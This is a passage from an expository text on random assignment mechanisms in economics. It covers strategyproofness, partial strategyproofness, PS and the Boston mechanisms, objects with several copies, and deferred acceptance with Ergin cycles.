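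The same kind of reasoning gives the next five rows. At profile V, for example, agent 3 has the same chances of a and b as at III, because the two profiles differ only in her swap of c and d. Agent 4 takes 3/4 of d. Agent 3 must take the remaining 1/4, since she prefers d to c and agents 1 and 2 prefer c to d. This leaves her a 1/6 chance of c.

At profile VIII, agents 1 and 2 each get a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 5/24. If agents 1 and 2 had any chance of d, agents 3 and 4 would have no chance of c, so agents 1 and 2 would each get c with probability 1/2. Each one's probabilities would then add up to more than 1. So agents 1 and 2 have no chance of d and each get c with probability 11/24, which leaves only 1/12 of c for agents 3 and 4 together.

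Profiles V and VIII differ only in agent 3's swap of a and b. By lower invariance, her chance of c must be the same at both, but it is 1/6 at V and at most 1/12 at VIII. So no mechanism can have all four properties. The proof extends to more than four agents by adding an object for each extra agent, who ranks it first while the original four rank it below a, b, c and d.

Replacing equal treatment with either of two other fairness conditions still leads to an impossibility. *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (Nesterov 2014) shows that, with four or more agents, no strategyproof and ordinally efficient mechanism satisfies weak envy-freeness or the equal division lower bound. Weak envy-freeness requires that no agent's lottery be strictly dominated by another agent's when judged by her own ranking. The equal division lower bound requires that every agent like her lottery at least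 as much as an equal chance of every object. So an organiser who gives everyone equal shares of all the objects cannot design a strategyproof way to trade these shares until no gains remain.

### Fairness between agents with different rankings

Equal treatment applies only to agents who submit the same ranking, whereas envy-freeness requires each agent's lottery to stochastically dominate every other agent's according to her own ranking. PS is envy-free, but Nesterov proved that no strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism is envy-free when there are three or more agents.

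The running profile alone shows this for three agents. Envy-freeness implies equal treatment, and the three axioms already determine all the probabilities at this profile. Agent 2, who ranks b, a, c, gets c with probability 1/3, while agent 1 gets it with probability only 1/6. If agent 2 mainly wants to avoid c, she prefers agent 1's lottery. Adding agents with their own favourite objects extends the argument to larger problems.

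Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, ask how efficient a strategyproof and envy-free mechanism can be. Even when all agents have different favourites, so that the only efficient assignment gives everyone her favourite, a strategyproof and envy-free mechanism that always gives every agent an object can guarantee each of the n agents her favourite with probability at most 2/n. With 100 agents, that is 2 percent.

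One mechanism reaches this bound by drawing one agent at random, letting her take her favourite object, and distributing the other objects at random regardless of the rankings. An agent whose favourite nobody else ranks first is drawn with probability 1/n and then takes it. If someone else is drawn, each of the n − 1 remaining agents gets it with probability 1/(n − 1), which adds (n − 1)/n · 1/(n − 1) = 1/n. The mechanism is strategyproof because an agent's report matters only when she is drawn. But RSD gives every agent a lottery that is at least as good, so avoiding envy this way would make agents worse off.

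Leaving objects unused raises the bound a little. For three agents, Basteck and Ehlers construct a mechanism that leaves each agent with nothing with probability 1/6. When the agents' favourites differ, it gives each agent her favourite with probability 5/6 instead of 2/3. The conflict gets worse if agents may rank an outside option anywhere, because a strategyproof and envy-free mechanism must then sometimes leave an agent with nothing while an object she would accept is free.

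### Waste when agents have outside options

RSD never produces such an outcome, but with outside options its lotteries can still be wasteful. In the earlier example with four agents and three objects, agent 1 ranks a above c, agent 2 ranks b above c, and agents 3 and 4 rank b above a. Each would rather get nothing than the object she doesn't rank. RSD gives the following probabilities.

| | a | b | c | Nothing |
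|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7/12 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1/12 |
| Agent 3 | 5/24 | 1/3 | 0 | 11/24 |
| Agent 4 | 5/24 | 1/3 | 0 | 11/24 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | |

Object c remains unassigned in the 4 of 24 orders where agents 1 and 2 are the first two to choose, because they take a and b and the others don't want c. Agent 1 gets nothing in the 4 orders where she chooses last and agent 2 does not choose first. The outcome of every order is efficient, but the organiser could give the unused chance of c to agent 1, who would then always get an object.

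In August 2026, Basteck and Ehlers proved that every mechanism that satisfies the three axioms sometimes produces this kind of waste. With at least four agents and three objects, there is a profile at which some agent gets nothing with probability at least 1/6 and an object she wants goes unassigned with probability at least 1/6. With exactly four agents or exactly three objects, the waste under RSD never exceeds this bound. Other mechanisms that satisfy the axioms are worse and reach 5/24. If the chances of all the agents who want the same unused object are added up, the corresponding bound is 1/4, and RSD attains it when there are three objects.

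These bounds concern the worst profile, so they do not tell an organiser how much waste to expect on average, but they do show that no mechanism satisfying the three axioms can eliminate it. Deferred acceptance with a separate lottery for each object is strategyproof, treats equals equally and wastes less by the first measure, but it gives up ex-post efficiency because two agents may end up preferring each other's objects. Agents apply to their favourites, each object provisionally goes to the applicant with the best lottery number for it, and rejected agents apply to their next choices until nobody is rejected. In the example, c remains unassigned only if agent 1 has the best number for a and agent 2 has the best number for b, each among the three agents who want that object, which happens with probability 1/9.

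### Partial strategyproofness

An organiser who gives up strategyproofness needs to know how much she is losing. Under PS, agent 1 in the running profile gains from a false report only if she likes b nearly as much as a. Under the Boston mechanism, an agent can sometimes gain from a false report regardless of her utilities. Mennle and Seuken measure this difference.

Shift an agent's utilities so that her last choice is worth 0. For a number r between 0 and 1, the utilities satisfy uniformly relatively bounded indifference, or URBI(r), if

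u(b) ≤ r · u(a) whenever she prefers a to b.

An agent's utilities satisfy URBI(r) if each object is worth at most r times as much as any better one. For example, utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0 satisfy URBI(0.6) but not URBI(0.5). A mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if truthful reporting maximizes the expected utility of every agent whose utilities satisfy URBI(r), whatever the others report. With r = 1, this is full strategyproofness.

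For fixed numbers of agents, objects and copies, a mechanism is r-partially strategyproof for some positive r exactly when it is swap monotonic and upper invariant. The first part of the proof shows that a mechanism meets both conditions exactly when any false report that changes an agent's lottery makes her less likely to get her favorite among the objects whose probabilities change.

To show that the two conditions imply this property, we turn the false ranking back into the true one. Suppose the two rankings agree on the top k objects and x is next in the true ranking. We move x up to its true place one swap at a time. By upper invariance, the probabilities of the top k objects do not change, and by swap monotonicity, the probability of x never falls. If it rises, x is the best object whose probability changes, because the remaining swaps all take place below x. If the probability of x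 stays the same, swap monotonicity implies that none of these swaps changed the lottery, and we continue with the next object.

The second part connects this property to utilities. Since there are finitely many profiles, there is a smallest nonzero amount δ > 0 by which a change in one agent's report can change any of her probabilities. Suppose that a false report lowers an agent's chance of a and leaves her chances of the objects she prefers to a unchanged. She loses at least δ · u(a) and gains at most u(b), where b is the object she ranks just below a. So she cannot profit if u(b) ≤ δ · u(a), which holds for all utilities that satisfy URBI(δ).

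Conversely, if some false report raises an agent's chance of getting a without lowering the chance of getting anything better, the agent gains from that report when they value a far more than everything below it. However small r is, some such utilities satisfy URBI(r), so the mechanism is not r-partially strategyproof for any r > 0.

### The threshold for PS

As the swap test showed, reporting b, a, c under PS costs agent 1 in the running profile a 1/4 chance of a and a 1/12 chance of c, and gains her a 1/3 chance of b. With u(c) = 0, this pays if

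u(b)/3 > u(a)/4, that is, if u(b) > (3/4) · u(a).

PS is therefore not r-partially strategyproof for any r above 3/4. To find out whether it is for r = 3/4, one would have to check infinitely many utilities at every profile. Mennle and Seuken replace this with a finite test. Let x be the truthful lottery and y the one from a false report, both listed in the order of the true ranking. Truth is best for all utilities that satisfy URBI(r) if and only if

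r·x₁ + r²·x₂ + … + rᵏ·xₖ ≥ r·y₁ + r²·y₂ + … + rᵏ·yₖ for every k from 1 to m.

With r = 1, this is stochastic dominance. In the example, the inequality for k = 1 always holds, and the one for k = 3 holds for all r up to 1. The one for k = 2 reduces to 1/4 ≥ r/3, so again r ≤ 3/4. A computer can run this test for every profile and every misreport, and with three agents and three objects no other case is more restrictive.

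With four agents and four objects, the threshold falls to 1/2. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d, agent 2 ranks b, c, d, a, agent 3 ranks c, a, b, d, and agent 4 ranks c, b, d, a. If agent 1 is truthful, agent 3 starts sharing a with her halfway through, once c is gone, and agent 1 gets (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4). If she reports b, a, c, d, she shares b with agent 2 and then a with agent 3, and gets (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). She gives up a 1/4 chance of a for a 1/2 chance of b, so she gains if b is worth more than half as much to her as a.

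### Why URBI(r) and not a larger set of utilities

An agent whose utilities violate URBI(r) may still have no reason to lie under a particular r-partially strategyproof mechanism. For example, PS is 1/2-partially strategyproof with five agents and five objects. Utilities of 7.99, 4, 2, 1 and 0 violate URBI(1/2), but a computer search found no profile at which an agent with these utilities gains from a false report.

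Mennle and Seuken show that one cannot enlarge the set of utilities for which r-partial strategyproofness guarantees that truth-telling is optimal without knowing more about the mechanism. If there are at least three objects, then for every r strictly between 0 and 1 and every utility function that violates URBI(r), there is an r-partially strategyproof mechanism under which an agent with that utility function gains by lying.

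For example, let r = 1/2 and suppose an agent values a at 10, b at 8 and c at 0. A mechanism gives her an equal chance of every object if she ranks a above b. If she ranks b above a, it raises her chance of b by 1/3, lowers her chance of a by 1/5 and takes the remaining 2/15 from the object she ranks last. An agent who prefers a to b and b to c gains by lying only if b is worth more than three fifths as much as a. The mechanism is therefore 1/2-partially strategyproof, but the agent in this example gains by lying.

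A mechanism's degree of strategyproofness is the largest r for which it is r-partially strategyproof. An organiser who knows only that a mechanism is swap monotonic and upper invariant cannot learn more about its incentives from any other single number than from this one.

### PS and the two Boston mechanisms

The Boston mechanism discussed so far is the classical version, in which a student whose second choice filled up in the first round still applies there in the second and wastes that round. In the adaptive version, which is more common in Europe, unassigned students apply to their highest-ranked school with seats left. We assume that a lottery breaks all ties in both versions.

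The earlier example in which the Boston mechanism fails swap monotonicity shows the difference. Under the classical version, agent 1 loses any chance of b by ranking c above b, because she applies to c after agent 4 has taken it. Under the adaptive version, she skips c and competes for b, so she gets a, b and d with probability 1/3 each under either report.

Mennle and Seuken prove that the adaptive version always has a positive degree of strategyproofness. The classical version has degree 0 when there are at least four agents and four schools and exactly as many seats as agents. With three agents and three objects, the two versions produce the same assignments.

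| Mechanism | 3 agents, 3 objects | 4 agents, 4 objects | More copies of the same objects and more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 1 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| PS | 3/4 | 1/2 | Approaches 1 |
| Adaptive Boston | 1/2 | 1/3 | Stays at 1/2 or 1/3 in the cases computed |
| Classical Boston | 1/2 | 0 | Stays at 0 with four or more objects |

Adding seats and agents while keeping the number of schools fixed does not make the adaptive Boston mechanism approach strategyproofness. Suppose there are m schools with equally many seats, exactly enough for everybody, and all agents submit the same ranking. A truthful agent then has a 1/m chance of each school. If she lists her second choice first, she is the only one to apply there in the first round and certainly gets in. She benefits if her second choice is worth more than 1/(m − 1) of her first and she cares little about the rest. The number of seats per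 school does not affect this comparison, so the mechanism's degree of strategyproofness never exceeds 1/(m − 1).

Under PS, the same lie gains an agent less and less as the market grows. She eats her second choice alone only until the first choice runs out, and one agent among many hardly affects when any object runs out. Fuhito Kojima and Mihai Manea showed in 2010, according to Mennle and Seuken, that for any fixed utilities, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under PS once every object has enough copies. Daniel Abächerli later proved that the degree of strategyproofness itself converges to 1. An organiser assigning places at a few large schools therefore gives up very little strategyproofness by choosing PS, while one assigning many single apartments may give up a lot.

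Among school choice mechanisms, the classical Boston mechanism gives the most students a school they ranked highly, followed by the adaptive version and then deferred acceptance. The order is reversed when the mechanisms are compared by students' incentives to report truthfully. But the first comparison uses reported rankings, which are less likely to be true under mechanisms that give students more reason to lie.

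### Why lower invariance is the condition to drop

Partial strategyproofness keeps swap monotonicity and upper invariance but drops lower invariance. One could instead keep lower invariance and drop one of the other two. Mennle and Seuken argue against this, since swap monotonicity is equivalent to strategyproofness for deterministic mechanisms, and upper invariance essentially prevents agents from gaining by cutting their lists short. Their stronger argument is that dropping either condition gains the organiser little.

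Dropping swap monotonicity does not make ordinal efficiency compatible with equal treatment, as the proof with eight profiles shows. For the case where upper invariance is dropped instead, Mennle and Seuken show that with at least four agents, no mechanism is swap monotonic, lower invariant, ordinally efficient, anonymous, neutral and non-bossy. PS has all these properties except lower invariance, so no lower invariant mechanism can match it on the other five.

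To see where the conflict arises, suppose that agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank d, b, c, a. Swapping a with d, and agents 1 and 2 with agents 3 and 4, leaves the profile unchanged. This symmetry and efficiency together imply that each agent gets her favourite with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each. Agent 3 then changes her ranking to a, b, c, d in four steps.

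1. She moves b above d. By lower invariance, her chance of c stays at 1/4. The conditions also imply that agent 4 now gets d for certain.
2. She moves d to the bottom. She had no chance of d anyway, so by swap monotonicity nothing changes.
3. She moves a above c. Efficiency still gives her no chance of a, because agents 1 and 2 want it more than b and she wants b more than a. By swap monotonicity, nothing changes.
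4. She moves a above b. By lower invariance, her chance of c is still 1/4.

Agents 1, 2 and 3 now have the same ranking and agent 4 gets d, so by equal treatment agent 3's chance of c should be 1/3. In steps 2 and 3, non-bossiness also keeps the other agents' chances unchanged.

### Mixing RSD with a more efficient mechanism

An organiser may find PS too easy to manipulate and RSD too inefficient. Mennle and Seuken (2013), in *Hybrid Mechanisms*, suggest using a lottery between the two. The hybrid runs PS with probability β and RSD otherwise, and agents submit their rankings before they know which one applies. For agent 1 at the running profile, reporting b, a, c instead of the truth raises her chance of b by 1/3 under both mechanisms and lowers her chance of a by 1/3 under RSD and 1/4 under PS. Under the hybrid, the lie therefore pays only if

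u(b) > (1 − β/4) · u(a).

With β = 0.4, b has to be worth more than 90 percent of a. Other profiles may be more restrictive, so Mennle and Seuken give an algorithm that checks all profiles to find the largest β for a required degree of strategyproofness.

The method works for any pair of mechanisms in which the first is strategyproof, the second is upper invariant, and any swap that leaves an agent's lottery unchanged under the first also leaves it unchanged under the second. For every r below 1, the combination can then include some positive share of the second mechanism and still be r-partially strategyproof. PS and the adaptive Boston mechanism each meet these conditions as the second mechanism when RSD is the first.

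Other combinations fail completely. One example is RSD combined with the classical Boston mechanism, which violates the condition on unchanged lotteries. Suppose there are six agents and six objects, agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other four rank c, b, f, d, a, e. If agent 1 swaps c and d, her lottery under RSD stays the same, because c is always gone when she would choose it. Under the Boston mechanism, she applies for d a round earlier instead of wasting that round on c, and her 1/6 chance of e becomes an additional 1/6 chance of d. She therefore gains from this lie under every hybrid with a positive share of the Boston mechanism.

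Mechanisms that maximize the number of agents who get highly ranked objects are not strategyproof, because they violate upper invariance. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c and agent 3 ranks c, a, b. Agent 3 gets c, and a lottery decides which of agents 1 and 2 gets a and which gets b. If agent 1 instead reports a, c, b, then b counts as her third choice, so the mechanism always gives her a. She raises her chance of getting her favourite object by swapping the other two in her report.

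Hybrids are ex-post efficient because their component mechanisms are. Where PS improves on RSD for every agent, a hybrid with weight β on PS gives each agent a fraction β of that improvement, which can be small. With four agents and four objects, a hybrid with a degree of strategyproofness of 3/4 can put a little more than 30 percent weight on PS, or 17 percent on the adaptive Boston mechanism. Suppose two agents rank the objects a, b, c, d and two rank them b, a, c, d. Each agent gets her favourite with probability 5/12 under RSD, 1/2 under PS, and about 0.44 under a hybrid with 30 percent weight on PS. Where PS helps some agents and hurts others relative to RSD, as in the running example, the hybrid does too.

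### Limits of the concept

Under a strategyproof mechanism, the organiser can tell everyone to report truthfully. Under an r-partially strategyproof one, she must add a condition about how strongly each agent prefers one object to another. Agents still don't need to guess what others will report, but they do need to know how strong their own preferences are. Agents are asked for rankings partly because these strengths are hard to state.

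The condition is demanding when lists are long, because it applies to every pair of objects. With r = 3/4 and ten objects, an agent's favourite must be worth about ten times as much as her ninth choice. A family that considers its three best schools nearly equal does not meet the condition. The condition also depends on the last choice, because every other utility is measured relative to it. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 satisfy URBI(0.6). If the organiser adds an object that the agent would hate, so that the utilities become 110, 106, 100 and 0, they satisfy URBI(r) only for r above 0.96. The advice may then no longer cover her, even though her feelings about the first three objects have not changed.

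Agents who do not meet the condition may gain by lying, but Mennle and Seuken show that when utilities run from 0 to 1, no agent can gain more than (1 − r) + (1 − r²) + … + (1 − rᵐ). With three objects, this bound is about 0.06 for r = 0.99. For r = 3/4 it is more than 1, so it does not limit the gain, although actual gains can be small. At the running profile, agent 1 gains at most 1/12 under PS by reporting b, a, c. When all three agents rank a, b, c, an agent can gain up to 1/3 under either Boston mechanism by ranking b first.

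A mechanism's degree of strategyproofness also depends on the size of the problem, so an organiser who has computed it for one year's applicants has to recompute it when their number changes or a new school opens. It can be computed exactly only for small problems, because the algorithm has to go through a large part of all the profiles, and sixteen agents with four objects have more than 10²² of them. For larger problems, the organiser has to rely on theoretical results such as the one on PS with many copies.

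Nobody has established which degree is high enough in practice. Mennle and Seuken doubt there is a general answer. They suggest estimating how intense agents' preferences are in each market, using surveys or systems in which applicants bid points, and testing in the laboratory whether people lie less when the degree is higher.

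## Objects with several copies

School places, dormitory beds and identical apartments are objects with several copies. Agents do not care which copy they get, and the organiser knows the capacities in advance. Many of the earlier theorems assume one copy of each object, and some fail without this assumption. In this section there are enough copies for everyone and every agent must receive one, except where agents have an outside option.

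### Results that do not depend on capacities

The swap test holds for any capacities because it concerns one agent's probabilities at a time, while capacities only restrict the sum over agents. Mennle and Seuken include capacities in their model. Strategyproofness and non-bossiness together also remain equivalent to monotonicity and to group strategyproofness with capacities.

Serial dictatorships are still strategyproof, non-bossy and Pareto efficient when objects have several copies. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) proves the same for sequential dictatorships under any constraint on which assignments are possible. With several copies, however, a characterization may fail because other mechanisms also have the properties it lists.

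### Neutrality when capacities differ

Svensson's theorem characterizes serial dictatorship by strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality. It does not extend to objects with different capacities, because then no mechanism is neutral, not even a serial dictatorship. Suppose three agents share two copies of a and one copy of b. If everyone ranks a first, two agents get their first choice. If every agent swaps a and b in their ranking, neutrality requires that the same two agents get b, but b has only one copy. Lotteries cannot be neutral either, because the expected number of agents who get their first choice is two in the first case and one in the second.

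An organiser could weaken neutrality to cover only renamings that exchange objects with equal capacities. If all capacities differ, every mechanism meets this condition, even one that ignores the reported preferences.

### Four agents and two objects with two copies each

Neutrality is possible again when all objects have equal capacities, but the theorem still fails. Suppose four agents share objects a and b, which have two copies each. With only two objects, each agent just reports her favourite. If two agents prefer a and two prefer b, everyone gets her favourite. Otherwise, the following rule determines who gets the less popular object, and it is the same whether that object is a or b.

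| Agents who want the same object | Who gets the other object instead |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| All four | 3 and 4 |

The mechanism is neutral because swapping a and b leaves the rule unchanged. It is efficient because an agent fails to get her favourite object only when both copies go to agents who also want it.

The mechanism is strategyproof whatever the table contains. If an agent does not get her favourite, at least two other agents want it, so at most one other agent wants the other object. Asking for that object would therefore only get her what she already has.

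Non-bossiness depends on the table. An agent can change her report without changing her object only if she misses her favourite under one of the two reports. If three agents want an object and the one who misses out reports the other object instead, two agents now want each object, and everybody keeps what she had. If all four want the same object and agent 3 switches, agents 1, 2 and 4 still want it, and the table still assigns agent 4 the other object. If agent 4 switches instead, the table still assigns agent 3 the other object.

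The mechanism is nevertheless not a serial dictatorship. When all four agents want the same object, agents 1 and 2 get it, so they would have to be the first two in the order. But when only agents 1, 3 and 4 want the same object, agents 3 and 4 get it, even though agent 1 would choose before them.

The check for non-bossiness in this example used only the rows for {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and all four agents, so the organiser can freely choose who misses out in the other two rows. That gives nine mechanisms for each of the six pairs that could win when everyone agrees, or 54 in total, of which only 12 are serial dictatorships.

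### Why neutrality allows more with copies

The same mechanism can be run as a trade. Agent 2 takes her favourite. Agent 1 then owns the last copy of the object that agent 2 took, and agents 3 and 4 each own one copy of the other object. If agent 1 wants to trade, she trades with agent 3 if possible and otherwise with agent 4.

With one copy of each object, a neutral mechanism cannot assign the remaining objects to different owners after the first agent takes her favourite, because those objects differ only in name. With two copies of each, agent 2's choice leaves one copy of one object and two of the other, so the organiser can treat the two objects differently without naming either.

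The construction extends to more objects. Suppose there are m objects with q copies each, where q is at least 2, and between q + 2 and mq agents. Agent 1 takes her favourite, x. The others then trade by top trading cycles. Each agent points to her favourite object with a copy left, and each object points to the highest remaining agent on its list. The list for x ranks the agents 2, 3, 4 and so on. For all other objects, the list starts with agents 3 to q + 2, followed by agent 2.

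Top trading cycles stays strategyproof and non-bossy here, because a cycle remains until its members trade. The whole mechanism is also efficient and neutral. If everyone wants x, agents 1 to q get it, so if the mechanism were a serial dictatorship, agent 2 would have to be among the first q to choose. But if agent 1 wants x and everyone else wants another object y, agents 3 to q + 2 take all the copies of y, and agent 2 does not get one. The theorem therefore fails for any number of objects when there are enough agents and every object has the same number of copies, two or more.

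### The step that fails in Svensson's proof

Svensson's proof begins by deriving monotonicity from strategyproofness and non-bossiness, and this step still works when objects have several copies. The proof then determines the agents' order from profiles in which they all submit the same ranking. In the four-agent example, such profiles show only that agents 1 and 2 come before agents 3 and 4.

The last step fails because it needs a shared ranking at which the mechanism makes the assignment that serial dictatorship would make at the actual profile. Suppose agent 2 wants b and the others want a. Serial dictatorship in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a to agents 1 and 3 and b to agents 2 and 4. But when all rankings agree, the mechanism always gives agents 1 and 2 the same object. No shared ranking produces the serial dictatorship assignment, so there is no profile from which to apply monotonicity.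 At the actual profile, the mechanism gives a to agents 3 and 4.

With several copies, the three properties also no longer imply efficiency, so an organiser who wants it has to require it separately. Suppose objects a and b have two copies each, agents 1 and 2 both receive agent 1's favourite, and agents 3 and 4 both receive the other object. This mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral. If agents 1 and 3 want a and agent 2 wants b, then agent 2 receives a and agent 3 receives b, and both would gain by swapping.

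### The outside option as an object with copies

An outside option is an object with as many copies as there are agents. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources*, study the case in which every other object has one copy and only the names of these other objects are interchangeable. As reported earlier, the mechanisms that remain are the binary serial dictatorships, in which the next agent can depend on who has taken the outside option. The reason is similar to the one in the four-agent example. An agent who takes the outside option takes none of the other objects, so the organiser can choose the next agent based on this without naming any of them.

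Pycia and Ünver point out that Svensson's short proof does not extend to this case, and their own proof takes up most of the article. However, if all agents must rank the outside option last and the mechanism must also be non-wasteful, only the serial dictatorships remain. Nobody then takes the outside option while a real object is left, so the organiser has no such choice to react to.

### Tie-breaking conditions

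The conditions that Feng and Coreno place on ties between agents with the same ranking make sense for any capacities. In the proof of their theorem on a fixed priority order, an agent j who has agent 1's favourite object copies agent 1's ranking. Agent j keeps the object, which contradicts agent 1's priority.

If the object has two copies, agent 1 may receive the second one when j changes her report, and the contradiction disappears. Requiring non-bossiness restores the contradiction, because j's change then leaves everybody's object as it was. Repeating the argument down the priority order shows that, for any capacities, the serial dictatorships are the only non-wasteful, strategyproof and non-bossy mechanisms that respect a fixed priority order. This argument does not settle whether non-bossiness is necessary when there are several copies.

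The theorem on sequential dictatorships fails. Its condition on ties, pairwise tie-breaking, requires that if two agents share a ranking, changing it must not reverse which of them does better. The following mechanism has the same four agents and two objects.

| Agents who want the same object | If it is a, who gets b instead | If it is b, who gets a instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 |
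| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| All four | 3 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

The mechanism is strategyproof and efficient for the same reasons as before. It is non-bossy because, when everyone wants the same object and two agents miss out, either of them can switch her report and the other will still miss out. For example, if all four agents want b and agent 2 switches to a, agent 4 still gets a.

Pairwise tie-breaking holds too. Suppose agent 1 wants b and agent 4 wants a. Between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 misses out whether both want a or both want b. Now suppose agent 2 wants b and agent 4 wants a. Agent 3 does better than agent 1 if both want a, and both get their favourite if they want b. The order never reverses in any of the six pairs when the object they both want changes. But every agent sometimes misses a when she wants it, so none of them can be the first to choose in a sequential dictatorship.

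### Trading cycles with copies

The same mechanism also matters for Pycia and Ünver's theorem that, when each object has one copy, every group strategyproof and Pareto efficient mechanism is a trading cycles mechanism. A natural extension would treat each copy as a separate object with its own owner or broker, and use a fixed rule to decide which copy an agent prefers.

This does not produce every mechanism. In one mechanism for four agents and two copies of a, agents 1 and 2 get a if both want it. If only one of them wants it and agents 3 and 4 do too, agents 3 and 4 get it. No agent is therefore guaranteed a when she ranks it first. Trading cycles always gives some agent this guarantee, because with four agents it allows at most one broker at the outset, so at least one copy of a has an owner, who gets a whenever she ranks it first.

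In 2011 Pycia and Ünver extended hierarchical exchange, and the proof that it is group strategyproof and efficient, to problems with outside options, where the outside option acts as one object with unlimited copies. Their proof that only trading cycles mechanisms have these two properties still relies on a single copy of every other object. A complete description for several copies would have to include joint claims like the one above.

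### Owners of identical objects

Ma's theorem says that when each agent owns a different object, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is strategyproof, individually rational and efficient. This uniqueness can fail when objects have several copies. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each own a copy of a, and agent 3 owns the only copy of b. If agents 1 and 2 want b and agent 3 wants a, agent 3 trades with one of them. A mechanism that always gives b to agent 1 in this case and one that always gives it to agent 2 can both satisfy Ma's three conditions.

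The same ambiguity arises when schools have priorities, which give students tradable claims to seats. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues, 2017) shows that top trading cycles minimizes justified envy among the efficient and strategyproof mechanisms if each school has one seat. When schools have more seats, top trading cycles has several versions.

To see how versions can differ, suppose school s has two seats and ranks the students 1, 2, 3, while school t has one seat and ranks them 3, 2, 1. Students 1 and 2 want t and student 3 wants s.

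- If s offers its seats one at a time to the highest remaining student, student 1 trades with student 3 and gets t. Student 2 then has justified envy, because t ranks her above student 1.
- If students 1 and 2 each own a seat at s from the start, student 3 can trade with whichever of them t ranks higher. Student 2 then gets t, and nobody has justified envy.

In data from New Orleans and Boston, Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues found little difference between the versions, but all of them produced much less justified envy than a serial dictatorship.

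### Random mechanisms

The four-agent problem has many deterministic mechanisms, but RSD is the only random mechanism that satisfies ex-post efficiency and equal treatment, even without strategyproofness. If two agents prefer each object, efficiency gives everyone her favourite. If three prefer the same object, two of them get it in every efficient assignment, so by equal treatment each gets it with probability 2/3, and the fourth agent gets the other object. If all four prefer the same object, each gets it with probability 1/2. RSD gives the same probabilities in each case.

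The reasoning works for any two objects with enough copies for all agents, because at most one of them can have more applicants than copies. PS gives the same probabilities, so it is strategyproof in these problems. Its lotteries are also ordinally efficient and envy-free. The impossibility results from the last section do not apply here, because they rule out combining these properties with strategyproofness when each object has one copy.

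This is consistent with the earlier example of four agents applying for two single apartments, where mechanisms other than RSD also satisfied efficiency, equal treatment and strategyproofness. Two agents in that example went without an apartment, and getting nothing is in effect a third object.

When agents may rank an outside option anywhere, RSD is again not the only mechanism that satisfies the three axioms. Basteck observes that Erdil's construction of other mechanisms requires an object with at least as many copies as there are agents. When objects have several copies, whether RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies the axioms thus depends on the number of objects and on which of them are scarce.

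#### Basteck's theorem

According to Basteck, his characterization of RSD by probabilistic monotonicity was the first that allows several copies.

With one copy of each object, the proof moves one object after another to the bottom of the rankings and treats each object's single recipient separately. With several copies, it first moves the object down for everyone who does not receive it, then considers the recipients one at a time. Either a recipient can move the object down as well, or she receives it in every assignment on which the mechanisms still differ, in which case the proof fixes her ranking.

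The second case requires a counting argument. Suppose object y has q copies and one of its original recipients gets something worse than y in an assignment on which the mechanisms differ. Moving y to the top of her ranking does not change the probability of this assignment, so it must still be efficient, and other agents must therefore hold all q copies. At most q − 1 of those agents can be original recipients. So someone who has already moved y down holds a copy, and both agents would gain by swapping, which contradicts efficiency.

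The theorem also extends Bade's result on random roles, which assumed one copy of each real object, to all capacities. It applies to both four-agent mechanisms above, so their joint claims and unusual ownership rules do not affect the probability of any assignment when the organiser draws the roles at random.

### Deferred acceptance

School priorities differ from ownership because an organiser usually wants to respect them, not let students trade them. The last section used deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, with lottery numbers. Here it takes each school's priority ranking of the students as given. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejected students apply to their next acceptable school until nobody makes a new application.

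Deferred acceptance produces a stable assignment, meaning that no student has an unacceptable school or justified envy, and no student prefers a school with a free seat to her own. Of all stable assignments, it is the best for every student. Deferred acceptance is also the only mechanism that is both stable and strategyproof, as José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà proved in 1994. The result holds for any capacities, but only if students can declare schools unacceptable. Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez (2026), in *Local Non-Bossiness*, note that uniqueness can fail if students must list all schools as acceptable.

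#### When deferred acceptance is efficient

Suppose schools s and t have one seat each. School s ranks the students 1, 2, 3, and school t ranks them 3, 1, 2. Student 1 prefers t to s, student 3 prefers s to t, and student 2 wants only s.

Student 1 applies to t, and students 2 and 3 apply to s, which rejects student 3. Student 3 then applies to t, which rejects student 1. Student 1 then applies to s, which rejects student 2. Student 1 ends up with s and student 3 with t, although each prefers the other's school. If student 2 had not applied anywhere, students 1 and 3 would both have got their favourite school, and student 2 would still have none. Deferred acceptance is therefore neither efficient nor non-bossy.

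Haluk Ergin showed in 2002 when this can happen. An Ergin cycle consists of two schools s and t and three students i, j and k such that s ranks i above j and j above k, while t ranks k above i. If s has qₛ seats and t has qₜ, there must also be qₛ − 1 further students whom s ranks above j, and another qₜ − 1 whom t ranks above i, to compete for the other seats. In the example, i, j and k are students 1, 2 and 3. Deferred acceptance is efficient if the priorities have no such cycle. For given priorities and capacities, it is either efficient, non-bossy and group strategyproof, or none of the three.

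Extra seats can remove a cycle. If s has two seats in the example, students 2 and 3 both stay there, student 1 gets t, and everyone gets her favourite. A cycle involves qₛ + qₜ + 1 different students, so no priorities can produce one if every two schools together have at least as many seats as there are students. Serial dictatorship is the special case in which all schools have the same priority ranking, which rules out cycles at any capacity.

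#### Local non-bossiness

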